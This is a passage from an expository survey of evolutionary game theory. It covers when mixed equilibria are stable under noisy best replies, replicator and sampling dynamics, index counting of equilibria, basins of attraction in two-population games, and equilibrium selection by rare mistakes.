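(0, A) in the top row and (B, 0) in the bottom row.

The diagonal blocks are zero because agents never meet their own population, so a population's state has no direct effect on its own payoffs.

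The matrix Q replaces C and converts changes in payoffs into changes in choices. It has a block Q₁ for population 1, a block Q₂ for population 2, and zeros elsewhere, since each population responds only to its own payoffs. Both blocks are symmetric, and whenever payoff changes differ across strategies, they shift choices towards the strategies that have gained. Their entries depend on the form of the noise. Under logit choice, if pᵢ is the share using strategy i, the diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and the off-diagonal entries are −pᵢpⱼ.

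The product QH has blocks Q₁A and Q₂B off the diagonal and zeros on it, so its trace is zero and its eigenvalues sum to zero. Each eigenvalue μ of QH gives an eigenvalue μ/ε − 1 of the Jacobian J. If any μ has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable once the noise is low enough. Because the eigenvalues sum to zero, one with a negative real part implies another with a positive real part. The equilibrium can therefore remain stable at arbitrarily low noise under a fixed Q only if every μ has a real part of zero, in which case every eigenvalue of J has a real part of −1.

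Within a single population, the corresponding matrix can have a nonzero trace, because agents who switch strategies affect their own group's payoffs. Its eigenvalues can all have negative real parts, as they do at an interior ESS.

### Stability under every form of noise

Real parts of exactly zero are easy to upset by changing the form of the noise. Suppose there are displacements ξ and η with

ξ·Aη > 0 and η·Bξ > 0.

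The first inequality means that when population 2 shifts by η, the strategies that gain users in ξ become more profitable in population 1. The second means that a shift of ξ in population 1 encourages a shift of η in population 2. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that when both inequalities hold, some form of noise makes agents respond in these directions, so that Q₁Aη = ξ and Q₂Bξ = η. The pair (ξ, η) is an eigenvector of QH with eigenvalue 1, and the two shifts reinforce each other at low noise.

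An equilibrium is stable under every form of noise only if it has no such pair of displacements. Whenever a shift in one population encourages a shift in the other, the second shift must discourage the first. For an isolated equilibrium that uses every strategy, this requires ξ·Aη to be a fixed negative multiple of η·Bξ. Such an equilibrium is therefore stable under every form of noise if and only if the game is a rescaled zero-sum game.

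Hofbauer and Sigmund give this condition an economic meaning. They define a *Nash-Pareto pair* as an equilibrium from which the two sides cannot both profit by deviating together. An interior equilibrium has this property exactly when the game is a rescaled zero-sum game. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) extends the idea to any number of players. It defines an equilibrium as *uniformly stable* if the eigenvalues of QH are purely imaginary for every admissible Q. If this holds at every point near a mixed equilibrium, no sufficiently small joint deviation benefits everyone.

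So and Ma interpret this as a form of collective rationality, but they count only what a player gains by deviating rather than keeping to the equilibrium mixture while the others deviate. This leaves out how the others' deviations affect the player's payoff. Suppose that half the passengers pay and inspectors check 10% of the time. Passengers then average −1.5 and inspectors 0.15, compared with −2 and 0 at the stable equilibrium, so both are better off. But inspectors would have averaged 0.3 if they had kept checking 20% of the time, so their own deviation lowered their payoff by 0.15. A stable mixed equilibrium can therefore leave both populations with less than they could have.

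So and Ma also study how quickly players learn such an equilibrium when they revise in small discrete steps. Lower noise brings the rest point closer to the exact equilibrium but requires smaller steps to keep it stable. The error after T steps is roughly proportional to 1/√T, which is slower than convergence to a strict equilibrium.

### Equilibria that are always unstable

In a rescaled partnership game, a shift in one population encourages a shift in the other, which in turn reinforces the first. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that every isolated mixed equilibrium that uses all n strategies in such a game is a saddle at low noise, whatever the form of the noise, because the matrix QH has n − 1 positive eigenvalues and n − 1 negative ones.

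Paths in these games still converge to the set of rest points at every noise level, because the players' common payoff, adjusted for noise, rises along every path. At low noise, almost all paths therefore end near a strict equilibrium, except in games with a continuum of equilibria. In a small version of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other accepts or rejects it, noise can create a stable rest point far from any pure-strategy equilibrium.

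In games of *strategic complements*, an agent has more reason to choose a higher action when others choose higher ones. Echenique and Edlin (2004) prove a related result for these games in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*. They show that mixed equilibria are unstable under a broad range of learning processes similar to fictitious play. The result requires only that the two sides' actions reinforce each other, so their interests can differ.

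Mixed equilibria are also unstable in almost all symmetric games when both populations have the same form of noise. If λ is an eigenvalue of the matrix for a single population, both λ and −λ are eigenvalues of QH. For example, in Rock-Paper-Scissors with payoffs of 2 for a win and −1 for a loss, the even split is stable within one population. Between two populations, under logit choice at ε = 0.1, the Jacobian has the single-population eigenvalues, −2.67 ± 8.66i, and also 0.67 ± 8.66i. The second pair corresponds to the two populations deviating in opposite directions, which is impossible with only one population. These deviations grow whenever ε is below 1/6.

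The analysis is harder if a mixed equilibrium leaves some strategies unused, because the entries of Q for those strategies go to zero along with the noise, and the outcome depends on how fast. For partnership games and almost all symmetric games, Hofbauer and Hopkins prove instability in this case only for logit choice, though they expect the result to hold for most other forms of noise.

### Equilibria that are stable under some forms of noise

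With three or more strategies, many games are neither rescaled zero-sum nor rescaled partnership games. One example is a version of hide-and-seek in which seekers and hiders each choose one of three places. A seeker earns 1 for finding a hider. A hider loses 1 if found in the first or second place and 2 if found in the third. In equilibrium, hiders divide equally among the places, and seekers divide 40%, 40% and 20%. The two sides have opposed interests in each place, but no single rescaling makes the game zero-sum, because the third place matters more to hiders than to seekers.

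Under logit choice, this equilibrium is stable at every noise level. Now suppose that seekers respond to payoff differences by switching only between the first place and either of the others, and hiders by switching only between the second place and either of the others. In both populations, the strength of response is 1.5 between the first and second places and 2 for the other permitted switch. The eigenvalues of QH are then about 0.24 ± 3.4i and −0.24 ± 3.4i, so the equilibrium is unstable at low noise.

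In *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria*, Ellison and Fudenberg study games with three strategies per player, where small differences in agents' payoffs provide the smoothing. According to Hofbauer and Hopkins, Ellison and Fudenberg's Monte Carlo experiment suggested that mixed equilibria are stable under some smoothing in a significant proportion of the games that have them. An analyst who knows how choices vary near indifference can therefore defend many mixed equilibria that the stricter test rejects.

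Hofbauer and Hopkins's proof for the stricter test uses every form of noise that comes from a penalty for precision, but random payoff shocks produce only some of these. If choices vary because of random shocks, raising one strategy's payoff must reduce the use of every other strategy, so all the off-diagonal entries of Q₁ and Q₂ must be negative. Hofbauer and Hopkins conjecture that mixed equilibria outside rescaled zero-sum games are still unstable under some noise of this restricted kind, but they could not prove it.

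The hide-and-seek game is consistent with the conjecture. None of the off-diagonal entries in the example is positive, and a little switching between the excluded pairs of places would make them all negative without restoring stability. Hofbauer and Hopkins knew of no game for which the two kinds of noise gave different predictions. With two strategies, the predictions are the same because any users one strategy gains must come from the other.

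### When payoff differences are permanent

If agents differ permanently in how much they like each strategy, the smoothing need not keep a fixed shape as it shrinks. *Evolution in Bayesian games II* (Sandholm, 2007) gives sufficient conditions for the resulting equilibria to be stable and for them to be unstable. According to Hofbauer and Hopkins, a 2003 draft showed that any mixed equilibrium can be stable if the range of permitted payoff distributions is broad enough.

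The coordination game shows how this is possible. Suppose agents in both populations have personal bonuses for the first strategy, ranging from −0.1 to 0.1. If the bonuses are spread evenly, each best-reply function has a slope of 10 at the midpoint, so the midpoint is unstable. Now suppose only 2% of agents have bonuses between −0.05 and 0.05, spread evenly, and the rest are split equally between clear supporters of each strategy. The slope is then only 0.4 and the midpoint is stable, because few agents are close enough to indifference to switch after a small disturbance.

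This stability is fragile. If both shares rise from 0.5 to 0.53, the first strategy's advantage is large enough that some agents who prefer the second switch to the first, and the populations continue towards the first. As the bonuses get smaller, the midpoint can remain stable only if the proportion of nearly indifferent agents also falls. That proportion does not fall if the distribution keeps its shape as it shrinks and has positive density at zero. The argument therefore requires a gap in the middle of the distribution of tastes, and applying it to a real population requires evidence of such a gap.

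### Hawk-Dove in one population and in two

Hawk-Dove is the simplest game in which the number of populations reverses the result. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) motivates the two-population version with conflicts between buyers and sellers. This version has three equilibria. In two of them, one population is all Hawks and the other all Doves, and in the third both populations mix.

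With the payoffs used earlier, Hawks in population 1 earn 1 − 2y more than Doves, where y is the share of Hawks in population 2. Hawks in population 2 earn 1 − 2x more than Doves, where x is the share of Hawks in population 1. Both α and β are therefore −2, and their product is positive. Relabelling the strategies in one population turns the game into a coordination game, since agents do best if one population plays Hawk and the other plays Dove.

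Suppose both populations start with 90% Hawks and use exact best replies. Their shares of Hawks fall to one half together, as the share in a single population would. But if population 2 starts at 89%, it reaches one half first, when population 1 still has 50.6% Hawks. Population 2 then continues towards all Doves, and population 1 turns back towards all Hawks. This difference could not arise within a single population, because everyone faces the same mixture of opponents.

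The two populations together earn more after leaving the mixed equilibrium, where everyone averages 0.5. When one population plays Hawk and the other plays Dove, Hawks earn 2 and Doves earn nothing. The overall average rises to 1 because Hawks no longer meet each other, but the population of Doves is worse off than before. Within a single population, the even split is just as inefficient but is stable because agents cannot coordinate on who should give way.

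These results assume that choices are close to exact best replies. Under *sampling dynamics*, agents judge strategies from a few observations, and a mixed state can be stable even between two populations. Suppose each revising agent tries Hawk twice and Dove twice against random opponents, then adopts whichever earned more in total, tossing a coin if they tie. The probability of choosing Hawk is

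B(y) = (1 − y)² + 2y²(1 − y).

At y = 1/2 this equals 1/2 and has a slope of −1/2. The product of the two slopes is 1/4, so the even split is stable. This doesn't contradict Hofbauer and Hopkins's theorem, which applies as noise vanishes, because with only two trials chance still strongly affects which strategy agents choose. With enough trials, agents almost always identify the better strategy, and the even split becomes unstable.

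### Agents who meet both populations

Many agents meet members of both populations. In Hawk-Dove with logit choice at ε = 0.25, the even split is stable if more than a quarter of meetings are within an agent's own population. To find the threshold at any noise level, let k be the probability of meeting the other population, and let u and v be the gaps in x and y from one half. Agents in population 1 face a share of Hawks that exceeds one half by (1 − k)u + kv, and their best reply to it has slope −1/(2ε). Near the even split,

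du/dt = −[(1 − k)u + kv]/(2ε) − u

dv/dt = −[ku + (1 − k)v]/(2ε) − v.

Adding the equations shows that the sum u + v always shrinks, at rate 1 + 1/(2ε). If both populations have too many Hawks, Hawk is a poor choice everywhere. Subtracting them gives the growth rate of the difference u − v:

(2k − 1)/(2ε) − 1.

This is negative, and the even split is stable, when

k < 1/2 + ε.

Noise therefore helps keep the populations alike. At ε = 0.1, the even split remains stable until 60% of meetings are with the other population. As the noise vanishes, this threshold falls to 50%.

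Under exact best replies, a small difference between the populations shrinks when k is below one half and grows when k is above it. Suppose 51% of population 1 and 49% of population 2 are Hawks. If k is 0.4, agents in population 1 face 50.2% Hawks and switch to Dove, which reduces the difference. If k is 0.6, they face only 49.8% Hawks and switch to Hawk, which increases it. When k is above one half, the two states in which one population plays Hawk and the other Dove are also strict equilibria. When k is exactly one half, both populations face the same mixture, so any division with x + y = 1 is an equilibrium, and agents have no incentive to stay at one point on this line or move along it.

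Evolutionary biologists have a version of the ESS for this setting. Dubey, Chakraborty and Chakraborty (2024), in *Oscillatory equilibrium in asymmetric evolutionary games*, use a definition of a *two-species ESS* under which, after any small displacement, the equilibrium mixture must earn more than the current average in at least one of the populations. For the even split in Hawk-Dove, this is equivalent to

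(1 − k)(u² + v²) + 2kuv > 0

for all gaps u and v that are not both zero, which holds when k is below one half. The terms in u² and v² come entirely from meetings within a population. Under an older definition by Reinhard Selten, no mixed equilibrium can be an ESS when these meetings are absent.

### Imitation instead of best replies

Best-reply dynamics are more favourable to mixed equilibria between two populations than the replicator dynamics, which describe reproduction or imitation. With two strategies in each population, the replicator equations are

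dx/dt = x(1 − x)α(y − y*)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)β(x − x*).

At a mixed equilibrium, neither population's rate of change depends on its own share, so the Jacobian has zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues again sum to zero, but there is no −I term to make them negative. Agents who imitate more successful neighbours have no reason to switch while the strategies earn the same, so a gap between their population's share and its equilibrium value persists.

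Hofbauer and Hopkins point out that under logit choice, the matrix Q is the same as the corresponding matrix in the replicator dynamics. So if μ is an eigenvalue of the replicator Jacobian at an equilibrium, the logit process has an eigenvalue close to μ/ε − 1 at low noise. At the even splits of the games below, symmetry makes this relation exact.

| Game | Replicator eigenvalues | Logit eigenvalues at ε = 0.25 |
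|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, two populations | ±0.5i | −1 ± 2i |
| Coordination, two populations | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and −3 |
| Hawk-Dove, two populations | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and −3 |
| Hawk-Dove, one population | −0.5 | −3 |

The two rules give different results only for matching pennies. Under the replicator dynamics, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along every path, so the populations circle the equilibrium forever. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. Over each full circuit, the average share in each population is one half, so the equilibrium still describes average behaviour.

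Hofbauer and Sigmund explain why, under the replicator dynamics, no mixed equilibrium that uses every strategy can attract all nearby states when agents meet only the other population. After a suitable change in speed, the dynamics preserve volume, so a region of starting states can stretch or bend but cannot shrink to a point. Only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. *What preferences can* (2026) reports the same result for *regularized learning*, a family of dynamics, including the replicator dynamics, in which players respond to running totals of past payoffs.

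Small changes to the imitation rule can remove this obstacle. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in games like matching pennies, the equilibrium becomes stable if each imitator observes at least two other agents instead of one. Reinforcement learning, in which individuals repeat actions that have given high payoffs, also converges in zero-sum games, although its average motion follows the replicator dynamics.

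When two populations meet only each other, it is not known exactly which games can have a stable mixed equilibrium. Hofbauer has conjectured that only rescaled zero-sum games can have one that is asymptotically stable under exact best replies. Hofbauer and Sigmund conjecture that, under the replicator dynamics, only these games can have an isolated interior equilibrium that is stable even in the weaker sense of Lyapunov.

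### How often random games have a stable mixed equilibrium

In *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, Song, Duong and Han (2026) estimate how common these outcomes are under the replicator dynamics. They give each population two strategies and draw every payoff independently from a normal distribution. If agents meet only the other population, an equilibrium in which both populations mix exists with probability 1/4, because each population's better strategy must depend on what the other population does, and this has probability 1/2 for each population.

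None of these equilibria is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics. Each is either a saddle or, as in matching pennies, a *centre*, which nearby paths circle. Reversing the sign of population 2's payoffs turns one kind into the other, so the two are equally common. Under best-reply dynamics, the centres become asymptotically stable, so about one random game in eight has an asymptotically stable mixed equilibrium.

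If agents also meet their own population, with all payoffs drawn in the same way, the probability that such an equilibrium exists is about 0.216. A quarter of these equilibria are asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics. Reversing the signs of one population's payoffs, the other's, both or neither gives four equally likely games with the same mixed equilibrium, and in exactly one of them the Jacobian has the positive determinant and negative trace needed for stability. Because of the relation between the eigenvalues, the same fraction is stable under logit best replies at low noise.

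The probability that a mixed equilibrium exists depends heavily on how the payoffs are drawn. When Song and colleagues instead draw the coefficients of the payoff differences independently, the probability falls to 1/12, but a quarter of the equilibria are still stable. With three populations and independently drawn payoffs, about 9% of games have an equilibrium in which all three populations mix, and in simulations only about a tenth of these equilibria were stable.

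## When do several stable equilibria coexist?

When players in two populations choose between the same two actions and do better by matching the other population, the game has two stable equilibria with an unstable one between them. Larger games can have many more equilibria, but where several are stable, there must still be unstable ones between or around them. The unstable equilibria help locate the borders between basins of attraction.

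### Why stable and unstable crossings alternate

Suppose two populations have two strategies each, and both best-reply functions are smooth and rising. A state is a rest point when x = B₁(y) and y = B₂(x), so x must satisfy

x = B₁(B₂(x)).

If choices are slightly noisy, a few agents use the first strategy even when nobody else does, so the graph of the right-hand side against x starts above the 45-degree line. It ends below the line because a few agents don't use the first strategy even when everyone else does. Unless the graph touches the line somewhere without crossing it, the crossings alternate in direction, and both the first and the last go from above to below.

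The slope of this curve is bc, the product of the two best-reply slopes. A rest point is stable where the curve crosses the diagonal from above, because bc is then below 1, and unstable where it crosses from below, because bc is then above 1. Stable and unstable rest points therefore alternate, starting and ending with a stable one.

A game can have more than three equilibria. Suppose half of each population adopts a technology once about a quarter of the other population has, and the other half waits until about three quarters have. The best-reply curve then has two steep steps and crosses the diagonal near 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The equilibria near 0, 1/2 and 1 are stable because the curve is nearly flat there, while those near 1/4 and 3/4 are unstable because it is steep. At the middle equilibrium, the eager half of each population has adopted, the cautious half has not, and almost nobody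 wants to switch.

Drawing both best-reply functions in the unit square also shows where the populations go. In each region between the two curves, either both shares are below their targets and rise to the next crossing, or both are above their targets and fall to the next crossing. Everywhere else, one share rises while the other falls, until the path enters one of these regions or reaches a rest point. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025) use this argument in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* to prove that every path converges. The agents in their model respond to samples of opponents' behaviour, but the argument holds for any rising curves with finitely many crossings.

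If one function rises and the other falls, the combined curve slopes downwards and crosses the line only once. If both fall, as in Hawk-Dove between two populations, we can relabel one population's strategies so that both rise.

### Counting equilibria with the index

With more strategies there is no single curve to draw, but each rest point still has an *index*, which is the sign (+1 or −1) of the determinant of the negative of the Jacobian of the dynamics. With two populations and two strategies, this determinant is 1 − bc, so the index is +1 at the stable crossings and −1 at the unstable ones. A rest point is *regular* if the determinant is not zero. McLennan (2016) explains in *The Index +1 Principle* that when all equilibria are regular, their indices sum to +1.

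To see why, we can start with noise so high that agents ignore payoffs. Their choice probabilities are then constant, and there is a single rest point, with index +1. As the noise falls, rest points can appear or disappear only in ways that leave the sum of the indices unchanged, usually in pairs with opposite indices. They cannot cross the boundary of the state space, because noisy choices always move the population inward from there. In the logit coordination game, for instance, the midpoint's index changes from +1 to −1 just as two new rest points appear, each with index +1.

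Every stable equilibrium that passes the eigenvalue test has index +1. The index is the sign of the determinant of minus the Jacobian, which is the product of the eigenvalues with their signs reversed. At a stable equilibrium, each real eigenvalue is negative and so contributes a positive factor. Each complex pair contributes a positive factor whatever the sign of its real part. If a game has n such equilibria, their indices add up to n, but the indices of all equilibria must add up to 1, so at least n − 1 other equilibria have index −1. Each of these has at least one positive eigenvalue and is therefore unstable.

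Strict equilibria also have index +1. McLennan notes that Gul and colleagues used this fact in 1993 to show that almost every finite game with n pure equilibria has at least n − 1 mixed ones.

An index of +1 does not guarantee stability, because two positive eigenvalues contribute two negative factors, which cancel. In McLennan's example, two players choose among three strategies and earn 1 each if they match. There are seven equilibria:

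- three where everyone uses the same strategy, each with index +1;
- three where both sides divide equally between two strategies, each with index −1;
- the even three-way split, whose index must be +1 to make the total 1.

Under logit choice at ε = 0.1, the Jacobian at the three-way split has a repeated eigenvalue of 2.33, so the split is unstable even though its index is +1. Rock-Paper-Scissors has only one equilibrium, which must therefore have index +1, but it is also unstable when a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it.

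The index can therefore rule out an equilibrium but cannot prove it stable, though it requires less information than a stability test. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) cites a proof that the index of an equilibrium is the same across a class of functions whose fixed points are the equilibria. McLennan also proves that adding or removing strategies that are not best replies at an equilibrium leaves its index unchanged. So an analyst who knows the payoffs but not how agents adjust can still reject an equilibrium with index −1.

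### Loops of equilibria

Some games have a continuous line or loop of equilibria. No point on it can be asymptotically stable, because a population shifted to a neighbouring equilibrium has no reason to return. The set as a whole may still attract nearby states. Demichelis and Ritzberger (2000), in *From evolutionary to strategic stability*, prove that a connected set of equilibria can be asymptotically stable only if its index equals its *Euler characteristic*, a number that describes the set's shape and is 1 for a point or a line segment and 0 for a loop.

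The theorem covers the broad class of dynamics that have a single velocity at each state, have exactly the Nash equilibria as rest points, and never move a population's mixture in a direction that lowers its payoff. Exact best-reply dynamics fall outside this class because they allow several velocities when strategies tie for best reply.

Two games with three strategies per player illustrate the condition. In the first, which McLennan takes from Balkenborg and Vermeulen, both players earn 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. The states where the two populations have no strategy in common form a loop of equilibria. Everyone earns 1 at these states, the highest possible payoff, and the average payoff rises at all nearby states outside the loop, so the loop is asymptotically stable. In the only other equilibrium, both populations split evenly among the three strategies. This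 equilibrium has index +1, so the loop has index 0, as the theorem requires.

The second game, from Kohlberg and Mertens, also has a loop of equilibria, but no equilibria outside it. The loop's index must then be 1, whereas stability would require 0, so the loop cannot be stable under any dynamics in the class. McLennan warns that this conclusion is delicate, since a slight change in payoffs can produce strict equilibria, which are stable.

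The condition is easiest to understand for a loop. If a loop attracts all nearby states, the flow pulls a thin ring of states onto it. Adding a slow rotation around the ring doesn't change the index, but it leaves no rest points in the ring, so the index must be 0.

Demichelis and Ritzberger point out that a slight change in the dynamics can remove every rest point near a set whose Euler characteristic is zero, such as a loop. The populations in the first game might then stay close to the loop but circulate around it forever. By contrast, a set with a non-zero index still has equilibria close to it after any small change in payoffs (*Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games*, 2024).

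### Basins of attraction with two populations

Local stability does not determine how large a disturbance a population can undergo and still return to equilibrium. Suppose buyers and sellers each decide whether to join a new marketplace. When a buyer meets a seller, both earn 2 if both have joined, 1 if neither has, and nothing otherwise. Joining is the best reply when more than 1/3 of the other population has joined. Write each state as the shares of buyers and sellers who have joined. With exact best replies, (0, 0) and (1, 1) are stable and (1/3, 1/3) is unstable.

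If both shares start above 1/3, both rise to 1, and if both start below 1/3, both fall to 0. If one starts above 1/3 and the other below, the outcome depends on which reaches 1/3 first. Suppose x, the share of adopters in population 1, is below 1/3 and y, the share in population 2, is above it. Members of population 1 start to adopt because y is high, while members of population 2 stop adopting because x is low, so the state moves in a straight line towards (1, 0). If x reaches 1/3 first, members of population 2 start to adopt again and both shares rise to 1. If y falls to 1/3 first, members of population 1 start to abandon adoption and both shares fall to 0.

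The line from (1, 0) through (1/3, 1/3) separates the two outcomes and meets the left edge of the unit square at (0, 1/2). By symmetry, the whole boundary runs from (1/2, 0) through (1/3, 1/3) to (0, 1/2). The basin of non-adoption lies below this boundary and consists of a square with area 1/9 and two triangles with area 1/36 each, for a total area of 1/6. The remaining 5/6 of the unit square is the basin of adoption.

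In a single population with the same payoffs, non-adoption attracts 1/3 of starting states and adoption 2/3. More generally, if agents adopt once a share p < 1/2 has done so, non-adoption attracts a fraction p of starting states with one population and p²/(1 − p) with two. At p = 0.1, this is 10% and about 1.1%. Adoption attracts more starting states with two populations because a high share of adopters in either one can lead the other to adopt.

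These areas are probabilities only if every starting state is equally likely. A new marketplace usually starts near (0, 0), well inside the smaller basin. It can escape with fewer early members if they all come from one population. If they are spread evenly, they must make up more than a third of both populations. If they all belong to population 1, just over half of that population is enough, or just over a quarter of all agents. From (0.6, 0), for example, population 2 reaches 1/3 after 0.41 units of time, when 40% of population 1 are still members.

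The boundary depends on how fast each population revises, although the stability of the equilibria does not. If population 1 revises twice as fast as population 2, its early members also leave twice as fast. More than 75% of population 1 must then start as members if population 2 has none, whereas about 41% of population 2 is enough if population 1 has none.

Zusai (2018), in *Distributional stability and deterministic equilibrium selection under heterogeneous evolutionary dynamics*, calls an equilibrium in a population with diverse tastes distributionally stable if the population returns to it from all nearby shares of agents using each strategy, no matter which agents use which strategy. This condition is stricter than the usual test if agents with more to gain switch sooner. If switching responds strongly enough to gains, there may be only one equilibrium that meets this condition.

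### Strategic complements

With two strategies per population, rising best replies ensure convergence. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001) prove a similar result in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* for games of strategic complements with any number of strategies. One state is *higher* than another if, for every level, at least as many agents use strategies above that level in the first state as in the second.

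Under smoothed best replies, if one population starts in a higher state than another, it stays higher. The same comparison applies to a single population at two different times, so if its state initially rises on every measure, it keeps rising and therefore converges. Paths that begin by moving up on some measures and down on others are harder to analyse, but Hofbauer and Sandholm show that almost all of them converge too. The exceptional starting states have zero volume. Like potential games, these games therefore have no cycles that attract nearby states. The result holds at every noise level, and Hofbauer and Sandholm extend their analysis to several populations.

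In a search model from Sandholm, agents choose how hard to look for trading partners, and their efforts are strategic complements, meaning that extra effort yields more when others search harder. Suppose effort levels 1, 2 and 3 have costs of 0, 1.5 and 4, and an agent's payoff is their own effort times the average effort, minus the cost. Level 1 is best when average effort is below 1.5, level 2 when it is between 1.5 and 2.5, and level 3 when it is above 2.5.

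With exact best replies, average effort moves straight towards the best-reply level. The population therefore settles at level 1, 2 or 3 depending on where it starts, unless average effort starts at exactly 1.5 or 2.5. The payoffs at the three levels are 1, 2.5 and 5, so a population that starts with little effort ends up with the lowest payoff. Three of the five equilibria are stable and two are unstable, the fewest unstable equilibria consistent with the index. The three-strategy matching game also has three stable equilibria but four unstable ones.

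### Agents who respond to samples

Agents rarely know the exact share of the population playing each strategy. Arigapudi and colleagues assume instead that each revising agent observes a random sample of opponents and chooses the best reply to it. In their first example, a single population plays a coordination game in which two players each get 1.2 if both choose the first strategy and 1 if both choose the second.

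If everyone observes one opponent, they copy that opponent's strategy, so the shares never change. If everyone observes two, they choose the first strategy whenever at least one opponent uses it. When its share is p, they choose it with probability p(2 − p), which is more than p when p is between 0 and 1, so the first strategy takes over from any positive share. If everyone observes three, they follow the majority, so the population moves away from an unstable rest point at one half toward whichever strategy is more common.

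Arigapudi and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same sample size, and it is greater than one, there is at most one mixed rest point and it is unstable. The same is true of two populations if everyone within each population has the same sample size, even if that size differs between the populations. In both cases, only coordinated outcomes are stable.

The stability of a mixed rest point depends on the slope of the response there. The probability of choosing the first strategy rises from 0 to 1 as that strategy's share does, so the response has an average slope of 1. When all agents have samples of the same size, the slope has a single peak, and the mixed rest point is close enough to it for the slope there to exceed 1, which makes the point unstable. If some agents have small samples and others large ones, the slope can have two peaks. It can fall below 1 in the dip between them,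 and a rest point there is then stable.

For example, suppose matching on the first strategy gives a payoff of 1.5 and matching on the second gives 1. A fraction θ of agents observe two opponents, and the rest know the exact shares. These informed agents choose the first strategy only when its share p is above 0.4. Below that, the only agents who choose it are those who observe two opponents and see at least one of them playing it, so a mixed rest point there satisfies θp(2 − p) = p, which gives p = 2 − 1/θ.

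| Fraction who observe two opponents | Stable shares of the first strategy |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0 and 1 |
| 55% | 0.18 and 1 |
| 70% | 1 |

At 55%, the slope at the mixed state is 0.9, so the state is stable. The Nash equilibrium at 0.4 is still unstable.

Here the mixed state replaces one of the coordinated outcomes. When two populations prefer different outcomes, however, a stable miscoordinated state can exist alongside both coordinated ones. In an example from Arigapudi and colleagues, matching on the first strategy gives population 1 a payoff of 20 and population 2 a payoff of 0.05, while matching on the second gives each a payoff of 1. Half of each population observes three opponents, and the other half observes 1,000.

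The state (0.77, 0.23) is then stable, although 65% of matched pairs fail to coordinate. Almost all the well-informed agents in population 1 use the first strategy. Those with samples of three also use it, unless all three opponents they observed used the second. In population 2, the roles of the two strategies are reversed. Each best-reply function has a slope of about 0.89, so the product of the slopes is about 0.79. Unstable states at (0.47, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.53) separate this state from the coordinated outcomes, so stable and unstable states still alternate.

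A similar effect occurs with logit choice when agents' noise levels differ. Arigapudi and colleagues study a coordination game that pays 2.5 or 1, in which 55% of agents have a noise level of 0.55 and the rest have 0.01. They find a stable state in which 21% of each population plays the first strategy. If all agents had the same noise level, it would have to be about 1 for at least 10% of them to play each strategy.

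### When every path leads to miscoordination

Both coordinated outcomes can also become unstable. Suppose almost everyone uses the first strategy, which population 1 prefers, and a small share e of each population uses the second. An agent in population 1 switches after seeing one exception only if their sample has size one. An agent in population 2 needs less evidence to switch and may do so after seeing one exception in a larger sample. The chance of seeing an exception in a sample of size k is about ke.

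Let s₁ be the fraction of agents in population 1 whose sample size is one. Let M₂ be the average sample size in population 2, counting a sample as zero if it is too large for one exception to change the agent's choice. The product of the slopes is s₁M₂, so this coordinated outcome is unstable if s₁M₂ is above 1. By the same reasoning, the other coordinated outcome is unstable if s₂M₁ is above 1, where s₂ and M₁ are defined in the same way with the populations swapped. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that when both conditions hold, the populations end up miscoordinated from every starting state except the two coordinated outcomes themselves.

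In one example, matching on the first strategy pays 5 to population 1 and 0.2 to population 2, and matching on the second pays 1 to each. Half of each population observes one opponent and half observes five. An agent who observes five opponents chooses its preferred strategy if at least one of them is using it. M₁ and M₂ are therefore both 3, and both products are 1.5. The populations converge to (0.63, 0.37), where about 53% of pairs miscoordinate.

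This cannot happen if both populations prefer the same outcome. Near that outcome, only agents with a sample size of one switch after seeing an exception, so the product of the slopes cannot exceed 1.

### Stable states that are not Nash equilibria

These miscoordinated states are usually not Nash equilibria. At (0.77, 0.23), about 23% of each population uses the worse strategy, even though the better one earns about six times as much. The state lasts because agents with small samples keep making mistakes that larger samples would prevent.

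Arigapudi and colleagues give two reasons why such agents might persist. Inexperienced people keep entering some markets. First-time home buyers, for example, deal with professional investors and may find it costly to get reliable data. People also tend to believe that a small sample is representative, a bias Tversky and Kahneman called the law of small numbers, so they may not look for more data.

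The argument from turnover is convincing for markets like housing, where many people take part only once or twice. The argument from bias is less convincing when people play often and can compare their earnings with others', since a sixfold difference would be hard to miss. Arigapudi and colleagues cite Larsen's study of wholesale used-car auctions as possible evidence. When the highest bid was below the seller's reserve price, the bargaining that followed failed about 35% of the time. Sampling could explain these failures, but the auction data are not a direct test of it.

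### Selection by noise

When several equilibria are stable, the starting state determines which one the population reaches, unless random mistakes keep moving it between basins of attraction. In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, studied finite populations whose members usually choose a best reply but occasionally make a mistake. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the long-run fraction of time the population spends there remains positive in the limit as the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

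If 100 agents in a single population each adopt once more than 1/3 of the others have, it takes 34 mistakes to leave non-adoption and 67 to leave adoption. When mistakes are rare, 34 are far more likely than 67, so in the long run the population is almost always at adoption. In symmetric games with two strategies, best reply with rare mistakes selects the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, the one with the larger basin.

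If revising agents make a mistake 5% of the time, this population takes more than 10¹⁷ units of time, on average, to leave non-adoption. For large populations, the starting state is a much better guide to behaviour over any realistic period.

Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, add attitudes to risk. Their agents value a random payoff R at

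(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where E is the expected value. Agents with a positive β seek risk and those with a negative β avoid it. In a single population, strong risk seeking selects the equilibrium with the higher payoff, and strong risk aversion selects the one whose strategy has the better worst case.

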